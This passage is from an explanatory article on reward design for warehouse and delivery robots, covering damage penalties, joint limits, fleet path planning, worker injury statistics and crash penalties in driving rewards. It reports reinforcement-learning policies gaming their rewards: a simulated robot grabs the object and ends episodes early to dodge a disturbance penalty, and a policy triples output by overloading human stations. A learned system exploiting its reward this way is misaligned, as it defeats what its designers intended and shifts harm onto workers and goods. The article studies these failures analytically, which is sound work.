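Most of the items this robot drops fall during placement. An item may catch on the elastic bands across the front of the shelf, or snag a neighbouring item and knock something out. If even 0.2 per cent of placements damaged an item, the robot would damage 12 items in a 20-hour day at the target rate.

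### Damage that the pick count misses

Amazon's Robin arms lift packages from a pile and place them on mobile robots. The fleet handled up to 6 million packages a day in 2023 (Li, Keipour and colleagues, *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation*, 2023). The main measure in the 2025 experiment was the missed-pick rate, the share of packages that don't reach the mobile robot, so a package that arrives with a crushed corner counts as a successful pick. A package that falls back onto the conveyor causes a delay, and one that falls outside it may be lost or damaged and needs a person to retrieve it.

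The arms choose their picks with a model that predicts success from past picks. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes how an earlier version ranked the possible picks and tried the most promising first. The 2025 work added a second model that adjusts the position and rotation of a proposed pick to raise its predicted success. To train it, the researchers shifted 1,000 real picks at random and recorded which shifts raised the success predicted by the first model.

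They compared the two versions on a million physical picks each, in test cells that resemble Amazon's operation:

| Measure | Ranking only | Ranking and adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Missed picks | 2.23% | 1.80% |
| Several packages lifted at once | 0.84% | 0.89% |
| No feasible pick found | 4.49% | 4.48% |

The adjustment prevented about 4,300 missed picks but caused roughly 500 more multiple picks. Li, Keipour and colleagues suggest that a better grip also makes it easier to lift a second package by accident. The model had learned only from missed picks, so its training did not discourage multiple picks. The trade looks worthwhile here, but a similar adjustment could also increase damage, and the missed-pick rate would not show it.

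Suppose a fast arm makes 1,000 picks an hour and damages 1 per cent of the items, while a careful one makes 900 and damages 0.1 per cent. With a reward of 1 point per pick, the fast arm scores higher. If each damaged item subtracts D points, the hourly scores are 1,000 − 10D and 900 − 0.9D, so the careful arm scores higher once D exceeds about 11. If a pick is worth 5 cents, 11 points are worth 55 cents, which is less than most products cost to replace.

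The training software can subtract those points only if it has a record of the damage. A customer may find a cracked screen inside an intact box days later, after several other machines have handled it. One remedy is to estimate the damage immediately from something the arm can measure. In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) say that a penalty for an impact should ideally reflect the probability that it breaks something, and that a robot could learn this from actual breakages. They didn't have enough data on damage to try it. A large warehouse might have enough if it inspects goods before and after the arm handles them. In the shelf-stocking system, a person already checks each item for damage before it goes in.

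Neither Amazon system uses reinforcement learning. Robin's pick models learn from labelled examples (supervised learning), and the shelf-stocking robot uses past placements to predict whether a planned one will succeed. The other studies below all use reinforcement learning to train a policy.

### Penalties on force, drops and displacement

A designer who wants to discourage damage directly can subtract one or more of these terms from the reward (k is a weight that differs from row to row):

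| Harm | Amount subtracted | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezing too hard | $k\,\max(0,\,F_t - F_{\max})$ | The right limit depends on the item |
| Sudden impact | $k\,\max(0,\,F_t - F_{t-1})$ | A slow squeeze costs little |
| Hard acceleration | $k\,\lVert \mathbf{q}_t - 2\mathbf{q}_{t-1} + \mathbf{q}_{t-2}\rVert^2$ | Ignores the weight of the load |
| Dropping an item | $k\,mgh$, once per fall | Ignores how fragile the item is |
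| Moving other objects | $k\,(d_t - d_{t-1})$ | Treats glass and tins alike |

Here F is the contact force, q the arm's joint angles, h the height of a fall and d the total distance other objects have moved from their starting places. The acceleration term compares three successive joint positions, so it is zero when the joints turn at a steady speed. The drop term is the energy of the fall. A 1-kilogram item lands with about 0.5 joules after falling 5 centimetres and 9.8 joules after falling a metre.

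### Hands that learn not to touch anything

Huang and colleagues trained a five-fingered robot hand, first in simulation, to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force. A successful press earned 1 point. With this reward alone, the hand learned quickly but hit the block hard.

They then penalised impact, which they define as the increase in force from one step to the next. Small increases are unavoidable, so the penalty rises slowly at first:

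$$r^{f} = -\bigl(1 - a(m)\bigr)\,m, \qquad a(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2(m-2)}}$$

where m is the impact in newtons and a(m) says how acceptable it is, from 0 to 1. An impact of 1 newton subtracts 0.12 points and an impact of 5 newtons subtracts 4.99.

A hand that goes from 0 to 5 newtons in one step therefore scores about −4. One that builds up the same force over five steps scores 0.4, and one that never touches the block scores 0. Pressing gently scores highest, but an untrained hand can't yet do this, so its first contacts are penalized before it has found the reward for pressing. In the experiments, hands trained with the impact penalty alone got stuck avoiding all contact.

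The researchers got round this by rewarding curiosity about the penalty itself. A second network predicts the impact penalty for each action, and the hand earns extra reward when the prediction is wrong but the actual penalty is small, which encourages light touches. With this extra reward, the hand learned as fast as it had without any impact penalty and pressed much more gently. Rewarding surprising movements in general worked less well, because the hand explored unusual finger positions and touched the block only a little.

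In a harder version, the block broke if an impact exceeded 3 newtons. Breaking it ended the attempt and subtracted 0.5 points, while a successful press earned 5. The penalty is lenient by the indifference test, since a hand that broke ten blocks for every success would score zero overall. Yet hands trained on this reward alone learned to avoid the block, because they broke it a few times before they ever succeeded. Adding the graded impact penalty helped, even though it increased the total penalty for contact. Like the speed-based wall penalty in Gran Turismo, it lets the policy improve gradually.

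The method also worked on a real hand pressing a foam block, with three training runs per variant. However, a warehouse gripper would need a separate limit on total force. Under the formula above, a gripper that tightens by half a newton per step until it reaches 100 newtons, enough to crush many products, loses only 4.7 points, less than it would for a single 5-newton tap.

### Knocking over the neighbours

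An arm can also damage items it was never meant to move. In *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated wheeled robot to pick up a household object and carry it to another place. The usual measure of success does not count anything the robot knocks over on the way. A robot trained with the usual reward pushed a coffee maker and a toaster off a kitchen counter while delivering a pot.

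Their penalty depends on d, the sum of the distances of all other objects from their starting positions:

$$r'_t = r_t + \lambda\,(d_{t-1} - d_t)$$

The robot loses points when it pushes an object away and regains them if it puts the object back. Without discounting, these gains and losses add up to −λ times the final displacement over an episode. The intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, but the potential isn't zero at the end, so the term changes which policy is best. In about 5 per cent of test episodes, the trained robot moved an object aside and put it back. A warehouse arm might do the same to reach a box at the back of a shelf.

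Ni and colleagues compared this fixed penalty with a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during training to meet a limit. They gave each approach 45 million frames of simulated experience and tested it in new rooms with new objects. A delivery counted as free of disturbance if everything else ended up within about a centimetre of its starting place in total. The figures are averages of five training runs:

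| Training | Delivered the object | Delivered it without disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Fixed penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Lagrangian, multiplier starting at 1 | 30.8% | 15.2% |
| Lagrangian, multiplier starting at 15 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No penalty at first, then fixed penalty | 80.1% | 46.5% |
| The same, plus predicting disturbance | 81.3% | 47.1% |

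Many of the robots trained with the penalty from the start avoided it by picking up the target object for the bonus and ending the episode a few steps later, before they could bump into anything. In 16 of the 20 training runs of this kind, including those with extra prediction tasks, the robot delivered the object less than 10 per cent of the time.

Delaying the penalty fixed most of this. The robot first learned the task for 20 million frames with no penalty, then trained for 25 million with the full penalty. Knox and colleagues suggested a similar approach for driving but did not test it. The delay is practical only in a simulator or with worthless test objects, because the robot spends almost half its training with no penalty for knocking things over.

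The Lagrangian method did badly, but its performance depended heavily on the starting multiplier, and the researchers report results for only two starting values. Even the best robot left something out of place in about 42 per cent of its successful deliveries, which would be unacceptable in a warehouse. The measure also doesn't count damage that leaves an object where it was, such as a cracked jar.

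### Keeping joints within their limits

Fast movements wear out the arm as well. Manufacturers set limits on the position, speed, acceleration and jerk of each joint, and a policy trained to move quickly tends to work close to them. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2021) compares penalties for breaking these limits with a method that makes it impossible to break them.

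At each decision, their software calculates the range of safe accelerations for each joint. The calculation has to cover more than the next step. Suppose a joint is 0.5 radians from the end of its travel and can decelerate at no more than 4 radians per second squared. Ignoring jerk, if it is moving towards that end faster than 2 radians per second, it will overshoot even under full braking. The software therefore allows only accelerations that leave a safe choice at every later step.

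The network then outputs a number m between −1 and 1, and the software converts it to an acceleration within the safe range:

$$a = a_{\min} + \frac{1+m}{2}\,(a_{\max} - a_{\min})$$

If the safe range is −4 to 2, an output of 0 gives −1. No output can take the joint outside its limits, so an untrained network is as safe for the joint as a trained one.

The test was an extreme one. A simulated seven-joint arm earned reward simply for moving all its joints as fast as possible. *Hard* penalties set the reward to zero when a joint broke a position or speed limit. *Soft* penalties reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed half its limit. The researchers trained each method until it stopped improving and then ran it 1,000 times. Speeds and positions in the table are fractions of the limit:

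| Decisions per second | Method | Average speed | Runs that broke a limit | Highest position | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Bounded actions | 0.91 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 240 | Soft penalties | 0.51 | 8.0% | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| 240 | Hard penalties | 0.71 | 52.7% | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 20 | Bounded actions | 0.88 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | Soft penalties | 0.44 | 1.2% | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| 20 | Hard penalties | 0.58 | 41.5% | 1.14 | 1.69 |

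The bounded arm was the safest and the fastest. It came close to the best possible average of 0.92, which is below 1 because each joint has to stop and reverse at the ends of its travel. The soft penalties made the arm keep away from its limits, which slowed it to about half speed, but it still exceeded them occasionally. The hard penalties were quite weak, since a zero reward is no worse than the reward for standing still. A large deduction might have prevented more violations, though it would probably have slowed the arm further.

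Bounding actions is the obvious choice when engineers can calculate the limit in advance, as they can for joints. The method here doesn't prevent collisions. An acceleration within the joints' limits may also still throw a package off its suction cups. To prevent this, designers can set the limits lower than the manufacturer does. For a heavy package, they could calculate the gripper acceleration that the grip can withstand and convert it into joint limits.

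Kiemel and Kröger's second task is closer to carrying goods. The arm had to roughly follow a set path while balancing a ball on a plate. With 20 decisions a second, the trained policy succeeded in 99.4 per cent of simulated attempts, compared with 0.6 per cent for an arm that followed the path exactly. With 240 decisions a second, the policy succeeded in only 0.5 per cent, perhaps because the ball reacts too slowly for the policy to connect an action with its effect. The researchers also ran a policy for this task on a real arm without further training.

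### Limits outside the reward on real waste-sorting robots

Google's waste-sorting project put almost nothing about damage into the reward. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) reports that a robot earned 1 point for moving a misplaced object to the correct bin and 0 otherwise. People labelled each attempt from images. Picking up a correctly sorted object and putting it back earned nothing, so the robot could not collect points that way.

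Three limits outside the reward protected the robots and their surroundings:

- The policy could choose only arm positions in a box around the waste trays, and the gripper couldn't point upwards.
- The arm stopped before any part except its fingers would hit something on a 3D map built from its depth sensors.
- All movement stopped if the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons.

Seven newtons is about the weight of a 700-gram object, so a warehouse arm would need either a higher force limit or one that excludes the weight of its load. Damage also matters less in waste sorting than in most handling tasks, because a crushed paper cup is no loss.

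The final policy sorted 84 per cent of misplaced objects in nine difficult test scenes, compared with 67 per cent for a version trained only in simulation. In three office buildings, the robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 39 to 53 per cent. These figures don't measure damage, but they come from robots trained on hundreds of thousands of real-world attempts, which is rare in this field.

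### Taking things from a person's hand

When a robot takes a small object from someone's palm, some contact with the hand is hard to avoid. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained an arm for this task with a reward that includes the force on the hand. They took 50 newtons as the threshold for discomfort. Reaching the object earns a bonus of 500 points, and the force term is

$$r_s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{without contact} \\ 50 - F_N & \text{with contact} \end{cases}$$

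where F_N is the force in newtons. (The paper writes separate formulas for forces above and below 50 newtons, but they simplify to the same expression.) The final reward counts this term twice and adds terms for smooth movement and for slowing down near the hand.

In 1,000 simulated handovers, an arm rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded 50 newtons 52 per cent of the time. Adding the force term reduced this to 13 per cent, and the full reward reduced it to 0.2 per cent. The force penalty is so small compared with the bonus that, ignoring the other terms, the arm would score better by pressing with 290 newtons than by not touching the hand. The arm learned to be gentle because gentle contact scored even higher, but the reward does little to discourage it from continuing when gentle contact isn't possible.

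The arm succeeded in about 87 per cent of simulated attempts, with a violation rate of 0.2 per cent. A Lagrangian method matched that violation rate but succeeded only 56 per cent of the time, and constrained policy optimization did worse on both measures.

For tests with people, the researchers added a safety filter, a form of barrier function, that limits the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules. At a mass of 0.93 kilograms, this limit allows speeds of up to 0.8 metres per second. Twelve participants held out five kinds of object in 360 handovers. The force stayed below 10 newtons in every handover and below 7 newtons in 95 per cent of them.

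Those results are good, but the filter was on throughout, so they don't show how gentle the policy would be by itself. Mulkana and colleagues say the energy limit also guarantees a force below 50 newtons, but the force depends on how far the gripper travels while it stops. Absorbing 0.30 joules over 6 millimetres takes an average force of 50 newtons, and over 3 millimetres it takes 100. A hand resting on a packing table can't give way as it would in mid-air. The arm was also imprecise. In a separate test of 30 real reaching movements, only half ended within a centimetre of the target, and some participants moved their hands slightly to help it complete the pick-up.

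### Allowing contact only while gripping

An arm that moves goods needs to touch things when picking and placing, but not in between. In *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) handle this with two modes. The gripper may touch its surroundings in *Engage* mode but not in *Protective* mode, where the software treats a box around the gripper as part of the robot. The box can be enlarged for a bigger tool.

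The reward covers accuracy and smooth movement. Separate safety costs, each with its own limit, count collisions, gripper speeds above 0.5 metres per second and joint speeds above 80 per cent of their maximum. In Protective mode, another cost counts any moment when a corner of the box comes within 2.5 centimetres of an obstacle. The learned policy takes over only when a second network rates the risk of a collision above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise a conventional controller moves the arm, because it is more precise.

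On a real six-jointed arm with one depth camera, the system avoided a fixed obstacle. In open space, it positioned the gripper to within about 0.01 millimetres, as measured by the arm's own joint readings. Each decision took about 6 milliseconds. A leading conventional planner averaged 468 milliseconds, long enough for an obstacle moving at 0.4 metres per second to travel 19 centimetres.

Moving obstacles were much harder to avoid. In 50 simulated trials at each speed, the arm hit the obstacle 6 per cent of the time at 0.2 metres per second and 36 per cent at 0.4. A simple method that pushes the arm away from nearby objects did almost as well with similar sensing, at 8 and 38 per cent. With perfect knowledge of the obstacle, the simple method's collision rate at the higher speed was only 18 per cent, so much of the difficulty seems to come from imperfect sensing. Thumm and Althoff's filter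 assumes that a person's hand may move at 2 metres per second, five times as fast as the faster obstacle. Even an arm that had learned to dodge well would still need a filter of that kind to work beside people.

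## Warehouse fleets: throughput, congestion and the pace of human work

A warehouse full of robots can become slower when each robot drives faster. Robots that follow one another down an aisle need room to brake, and stopping distance grows faster than speed. If every robot is L metres long and keeps a gap equal to its stopping distance, the number that pass a given point each second is

$$q = \frac{v}{L + v\,t_r + v^2/2a}$$

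where v is the speed, t_r the reaction time and a the braking. With one-metre robots that react in 0.2 seconds and brake at 1 m/s², an aisle carries about 35 robots a minute at 1 metre per second and 37 at 1.4. At 2 metres per second it is back to 35, and at 3 it carries only about 30. A lone robot in an empty aisle still finishes soonest at top speed, so a reward for its own speed gives it no reason to slow down for the others.

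Adding robots can backfire too. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, the paper behind the MIT and Symbotic traffic system, simulated fleets of different sizes on two warehouse maps. With a simple planner that gave robots priority at random, total output fell as the fleet grew:

| Robots | Jobs completed, Amazon-style map | Jobs completed, Symbotic-style map |
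|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2,302 | 1,269 |
| 100 | 2,249 | 1,085 |
| 120 | 1,961 | 716 |

On the second map, 40 extra robots cut output by 44 per cent.

### Rewarding the fleet instead of the robot

In earlier sections, each robot's reward depends only on its own trip. Suppose a robot is blocking the entrance to an aisle and can save eight others five seconds each by backing up for five seconds. With a penalty of 0.1 points per second, backing up loses the robot 0.5 points and saves the others 4. If each robot learns only from its own return, training discourages backing up. A fleet-level reward sums or averages the results of all the robots, so it encourages backing up, which gains the fleet 3.5 points in total.

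But an average can hide a robot that never arrives, just as it hid the cars waiting on the slip road in the motorway experiment. A fleet-level reward also makes it hard to tell which robot's decision helped. Zheng and colleagues reduce that problem by having the network decide only the order in which robots plan their routes.

### The MIT and Symbotic system

The software makes a new plan every five time steps:

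1. It finds each robot's shortest route to its next goals, ignoring the other robots.
2. A neural network takes in these routes and ranks the whole fleet. In the main tests it proposes five different rankings.
3. For each ranking, a conventional planner works out routes one robot at a time. The first robot has to avoid only the racks. Each later robot also has to avoid the routes of those ahead of it in the ranking.
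4. The software keeps the ranking that gives short routes and leaves the fewest robots without one.
5. If some robots still have no workable route, a repair routine makes robots wait wherever two would otherwise collide.
6. The robots carry out the first five steps of a 20-step plan.

The ranking matters because a robot ranked early can take the only free path through a junction. Trying every ranking is infeasible, since 120 robots can be ranked in about 6.7 × 10^198 ways.

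The network learns from this reward, where N is the number of robots:

$$R = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(d_i + 1{,}000\,c_i + 1{,}000\,s_i\bigr)$$

Here d_i is robot i's average distance from its upcoming goals, in grid squares. The term c_i is 1 if the robot's plan keeps it still for the next five steps, and s_i is 1 if the planner found no route for it. In a fleet of 100, one stalled robot subtracts 10 points, as much as moving every robot 10 squares further from its goals. When Zheng and colleagues set either penalty to zero, the trained system completed fewer jobs. Raising either one to 10,000 brought little or no further benefit.

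The reward has no collision term because the planner handles collision avoidance. It uses distance as a proxy for throughput, as the Gran Turismo reward used progress as a proxy for lap time.

Racks and other obstacles fill 15 per cent of the Amazon-style map, which is half the size of the version in earlier research. They fill 57 per cent of the Symbotic-style map, which has narrow cross-aisles and separate areas for incoming and outgoing goods. This map copies the shape of a Symbotic warehouse but not its exact dimensions. Each test lasted 800 time steps, and the results are averages over 16 random starting arrangements.

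The trained network gave high priority to robots deep inside a jam and low priority to those at its edge. Robots at the edge then sometimes drove away from their goals to let the others out. In one test, the researchers let random priorities build up a jam for 30 planning rounds before switching the network on, and the jam cleared.

### Where the 25 per cent comes from

MIT describes the result as a gain of about 25 per cent "over other methods". In the paper, this is the gain from using learned priorities instead of random ones in the same planner. The individual gains behind that figure range from 3 per cent, with 80 robots on the Amazon-style map, to 80 per cent, with 120 robots on the Symbotic-style map and only one ranking per plan.

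The learned system's lead is smaller against stronger planners. WPPL, which won a 2023 robot coordination competition, completed 7 to 8 per cent fewer jobs than the learned system on the first map and about 11 per cent fewer on the second. RH-PBS, which searches for good priorities as it plans, beat the learned system with 80 robots on the Symbotic-style map, but its performance fell sharply with 120.

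A warehouse operator can also choose the size of the fleet. The researchers therefore compared each method at the fleet size and planning distance that suited it best:

| Method | Jobs completed, Amazon-style map | Jobs completed, Symbotic-style map |
|---|---|---|
| RH-PBS | 2,343 | 1,666 |
| WPPL | 3,132 | 1,389 |
| Random priorities | 3,170 | 1,611 |
| Learned priorities | 3,364 | 1,740 |

The learned system beats the best alternative by 6 per cent on one map and 4 per cent on the other in this comparison, which seems the fairest one for a buyer. Those gains would still be valuable in a large warehouse, but they are far below 25 per cent.

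The network worked with fleet sizes it had not been trained on and with four rearranged versions of the Symbotic-style map. It currently needs retraining for a map of a different size.

### What the planner guarantees

Within each plan, no two robots occupy the same square at the same time, and no two swap places head-on. The planner and the repair routine enforce these rules whatever ranking the network produces, so an untrained network would cause more jams but no more collisions. The advantage of dividing the work this way is that a faulty reward can reduce the warehouse's output but can't make two planned routes collide.

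With 120 robots on the Symbotic-style map, the chosen ranking left at least one robot without a workable route in 97 per cent of planning rounds, so the repair routine was needed in nearly every round. The routine keeps the robots apart but doesn't guarantee that they make progress. For example, robots in a loop can each wait for the next one to move. Zheng and colleagues say such deadlocks were uncommon in their tests.

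The guarantee applies to the plan, but real robots can depart from the plan. In the simulation, all robots move at the same time, by exactly one square per time step. One robot may enter a square just as another leaves it, so if the leading robot's wheels slip and it stays put, a follower that keeps to its plan will run into the back of it. The paper leaves random delays to future work.

There are no people in the model either. On a real floor, each robot would need its own safety filter to stop for a worker or a fallen box. Every such stop also puts the robot behind schedule, and the other robots' routes then rely on a square being free when it isn't. The filters therefore have to prevent collisions between robots as well, at least until the next plan. (The records behind Amazon's DeepFleet traffic predictions should include such delays, but a prediction doesn't decide which robot should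 give way.)

### Charging, totes and conveyors

Scheduling rewards can fail even at the one thing they measure. Bischoff, Rinciog and Meyer (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions*, simulated 40 robots sharing three charging stations in a hygiene-paper warehouse. After each job, the policy decided whether the robot should charge, and to what level. The researchers wanted to minimise service time, the time from an order's arrival to its completion. They trained policies with different rewards and tested them on weeks of orders that the policies had not seen:

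| Reward | Average service time | Longest queue of outgoing orders |
|---|---|---|
| Average service time so far | 4,898 s | 950 |
| Number of waiting orders | 675 s | 290 |
| Both, plus a bonus for free robots when orders are waiting | 589 s | 290 |
| None (best hand-written rule) | 702 s | 290 |

The reward based directly on service time produced by far the worst service times, about seven times as long as those under the hand-written rule. This is probably because an average over a whole week hardly reacts to any one decision. After 30,000 orders, one that takes a minute longer raises the average by 0.002 seconds. The number of waiting orders is a less direct measure, but it changes soon after a bad decision.

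The best of these policies also made each robot drive about 6 per cent further than the hand-written rule did, probably because of extra trips to the chargers. More driving means more chances to hit something, and the reward has no term for that risk. The simulation also leaves out battery wear.

In the tote-allocation work, Sengupta and colleagues rewarded their policy for the number of totes emptied per hour. They also set four limits, including one on the queues at human stations and another on those at robotic stations. As in the constrained methods described earlier, the software adjusted a multiplier for each limit during training. A policy trained without the limits shows what they prevented:

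| | With limits | Without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Totes emptied per hour | 20.5 | 61.8 |
| Queues at human stations | 83 below the limit | 563 above the limit |
| Queues at robotic stations | 258 below the limit | 744 below the limit |

The unlimited policy tripled output by giving people much more work while the robotic stations had spare capacity. In this model, people can handle any item but robots often fail to empty a full tote, so a policy rewarded only for output tends to send work to the human stations.

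A queue limit only partly protects people. It caps the work waiting for them, but a warehouse can shorten the queue by making them work faster. The limit also holds only on average over a simulated ten-day period.

The Amazon policy for labelling machines, which Li and colleagues trained on historical logs, balances two kinds of congestion. The reward combines the fullness of the conveyors after the machines with the backlog in front of them:

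$$\text{backlog rate} = \frac{\text{packages packed} - \text{packages labelled}}{\text{packages packed}}$$

Training was most stable when the backlog had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 and the conveyors had the rest. Policies became less reliable when the backlog had a weight of 0.5 or more. Giving the conveyors more weight makes sense because a jam can stop everything upstream. The trained policy held packages back for longer at busy times and for less time at quiet ones. Its estimated advantage over the existing control was 6.2 per cent at quiet times but only 1.9 per cent at busy ones.

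The backlog rate doesn't depend on how hard people work. If packers finish 1,000 packages and the machines label 900, the rate is 10 per cent. If the packers speed up to 1,100 and the machines to 990, it is still 10 per cent.

None of the three rewards counts collisions or injuries, and each has further gaps:

| System | What the reward or its limits cover | Other harms left out |
|---|---|---|
| Robot charging | Service time, waiting orders, free robots | Extra driving, battery wear |
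| Tote allocation | Totes emptied, queues, mix of totes | Strain on workers, damaged items |
| Conveyor flow | Backlog before labelling, congestion after it | Packages crushed in jams, the packers' pace |

Leaving collisions out of the reward is reasonable if another part of the system prevents them. This reasoning doesn't extend to the pace of human work, because a safety filter that stops a robot in front of a person doesn't limit how many items that person has to lift.

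### Injuries at robotic warehouses

Workers may have to pick much faster when robots bring them the shelves. Carrier Management (2020), summarising an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, reports that Amazon expected workers to pick about 100 items an hour (one every 36 seconds) at traditional sites and up to 400 (one every 9 seconds) at robotic ones.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), published in *ILR Review*, compares injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots, using data from the late 2010s. Robotic sites had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones.

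George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) defines severe injuries as those that make people miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often lead to lighter duties instead of time off.

Whether the total number of injuries rises depends on the mix at the start. A site with 10 injuries of each kind would go from 20 to about 24. The total would fall only if a traditional site had nearly twice as many severe injuries as non-severe ones. (A plain count treats a sprained wrist and a broken leg as equal, so a site could have more injuries and still do less harm.)

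The researchers attribute at least part of the rise to the faster pace. George Mason University reports that non-severe injuries increased especially during busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting, but some reported targets two to three times as high as at traditional sites, and work so repetitive that they burned out or "zoned out".

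The study shows an association, and robotic sites may differ from traditional ones in other ways, such as their age, size or the goods they handle. The way injuries are defined may also affect the results. If robotic sites have more light work, a worker with a bad back might stay on light duty there but take time off at a traditional site, so the same injury would count as non-severe at the first and severe at the second. That could explain part of both results, though not why the increase was concentrated in busy periods.

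The study shows that automation can change the harm people suffer even when no robot touches them. It doesn't trace any injury to a learned reward. It compares sites with and without robots, regardless of the software controlling them, and its data predate the everyday use of robots trained by reinforcement learning.

### The dispute over Amazon's figures

The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, a rate over 54 per cent higher than at its other sites, according to OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*. This seems to contradict the 40 per cent fall in severe injuries, but "serious" and "severe" probably mean different things here.

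*Failure To Deliver* (2025), a later report by the Strategic Organizing Center coalition, puts Amazon's 2024 rate for all injuries at 6.0 per 100 workers and the rate of serious injuries at its warehouses at 5.9. "Serious" must therefore cover nearly all injuries, probably including the light-duty cases that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe. With a definition that broad, a higher rate of serious injuries at robotic sites fits their results quite well.

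The same report puts the serious injury rate at other companies' warehouses at 3.0, about half of Amazon's. Amazon's company-wide figures, which it submits to the US workplace safety regulator, show that its rate for all injuries fell from 6.6 per 100 workers in 2020 to 6.0 in 2024. The Strategic Organizing Center counters that Amazon had promised to halve the rate by 2025. Company-wide rates are weak evidence about robots because they combine robotic and traditional sites.

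The argument has continued with newer machines. Amazon presents its Sequoia system, which brings totes to workers at a comfortable height, as a safety improvement. In Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety* (2023), the coalition's safety director recalls that Amazon said much the same about its first shelf-carrying robots. An Amazon spokesperson replied that the company tests its technology properly before introducing it.

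Studies of robots in other workplaces also report mixed results. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites research that links robots to fewer work injuries in the United States and Germany and fewer accidents in Italy. But in Norwegian manufacturing, sick leave rose after robots were introduced, particularly for muscle and joint problems among workers in routine manual jobs. Much of this research concerns factories, where a robot often replaces the person doing the lifting, while in a warehouse where robots bring the shelves, a person still does the picking.

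### Putting pace into the objective

Better fleet software could add to the pressure on workers. If a new scheduling policy brings shelves to the picking stations 25 per cent faster, a warehouse can open more stations, or keep the same number of people and raise each person's target from 400 items an hour to 500, which leaves 7.2 seconds per item. Managers make that choice, but a policy trained on throughput will supply the shelves either way.

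A designer could treat pace as a safety constraint, for instance by limiting the number of items each worker handles above an agreed hourly rate. When someone reached the limit, the software would send work to another station or release it later. The limit would have to apply to each person and each hour, because a yearly average could let quiet months offset an excessive pace during peaks such as Prime Day.

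## Delivery vehicles and pavement robots

Warehouse operators can train staff, fence off aisles and decide who enters the building, but a delivery robot on a public street meets children, cyclists and drivers who know nothing about it, and it has to obey traffic law. It can also hurt people without touching them, in which case a collision penalty is zero. For example, it may stop on a dropped kerb and force a wheelchair user into the road, or roll in front of a bus and make the driver brake hard enough to throw passengers off their feet.

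Stopping, the usual fallback of a safety filter, isn't always safe in the street. A robot crossing a 12-metre road at 1.5 metres per second takes 8 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h covers 111 metres in that time. If the robot stops halfway because a pedestrian comes close, it blocks a lane, so it has to check the whole crossing before it leaves the kerb. At Coco 2's top speed of 13 miles per hour, the crossing would take about 2 seconds and the car would cover 29 metres. Driving faster reduces the robot's exposure to cars but makes it more dangerous to pedestrians.

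### What a collision costs in driving time

Published rewards for road vehicles differ enormously in how heavily they penalise a crash. Cai and Hsu (2021), in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car driving through Meskel Square in Addis Ababa among 110 other vehicles and pedestrians, with no working traffic rules. At each step the reward is

$$r = 4\,\frac{v-6}{6} - 1{,}000\,(v^2+0.5)\,[\text{collision}] - 0.1\,[\text{braking}] - 4\,[\text{lane change}]$$

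where v is the car's speed in metres per second and each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The car's top speed is 6 metres per second, about the same as Coco 2's. A stationary car loses 4 points per step, and there are three steps a second. An impact at 6 metres per second subtracts 36,500 points, as much as standing still for 9,125 steps, or about 51 minutes. The gentlest possible touch subtracts 500 points, or 42 seconds of standing still.

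The reward in *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* also has terms for progress and speed:

$$r = 1.5\,(x_{t+1}-x_t) + 0.5\,\frac{v}{v_{\max}} - 5\,[\text{collision}] + 10\,[\text{arrival}]$$

Here x is the distance travelled along the road in metres. The car earns 1.5 points per metre, so 3.3 metres of progress make up for a crash. At 13 metres per second, this takes a quarter of a second. With the speed term alone, it would take ten steps at full speed.

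*Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Mu and colleagues, 2022) used the CARLA driving simulator. At each step, which lasts a tenth of a second, the car receives a reward equal to its speed in metres per second. It loses 200 points for a collision, 10 per step for exceeding 8 metres per second, and 10 for being within 8 metres of the vehicle in front without braking firmly. Smaller terms cover steering and lane position.

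| Reward | Collision penalty | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded junction, 2021 | 36,500 at 6 m/s | 51 minutes at a standstill |
| CARLA town, 2022 | 200 | 2.5 seconds of driving at 8 m/s |
| Mixed traffic, 2024 | 5 | 3.3 metres of progress |

The CARLA reward also penalises crashes implicitly, because a crash ends the episode and the car forfeits all later reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, steady driving at 8 metres per second is worth about 8 ÷ 0.01 = 800 points, four times the stated penalty. The loss is much smaller if the car is likely to stay stuck in traffic.

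Gao and colleagues set the penalty for leaving the lane at only 1 point per step, and warn that a car punished too heavily tends to wait for the episode to run out. They say a collision should have a large penalty. The car also loses 0.1 points at every step, which is meant to keep it moving.

### What those rewards produced

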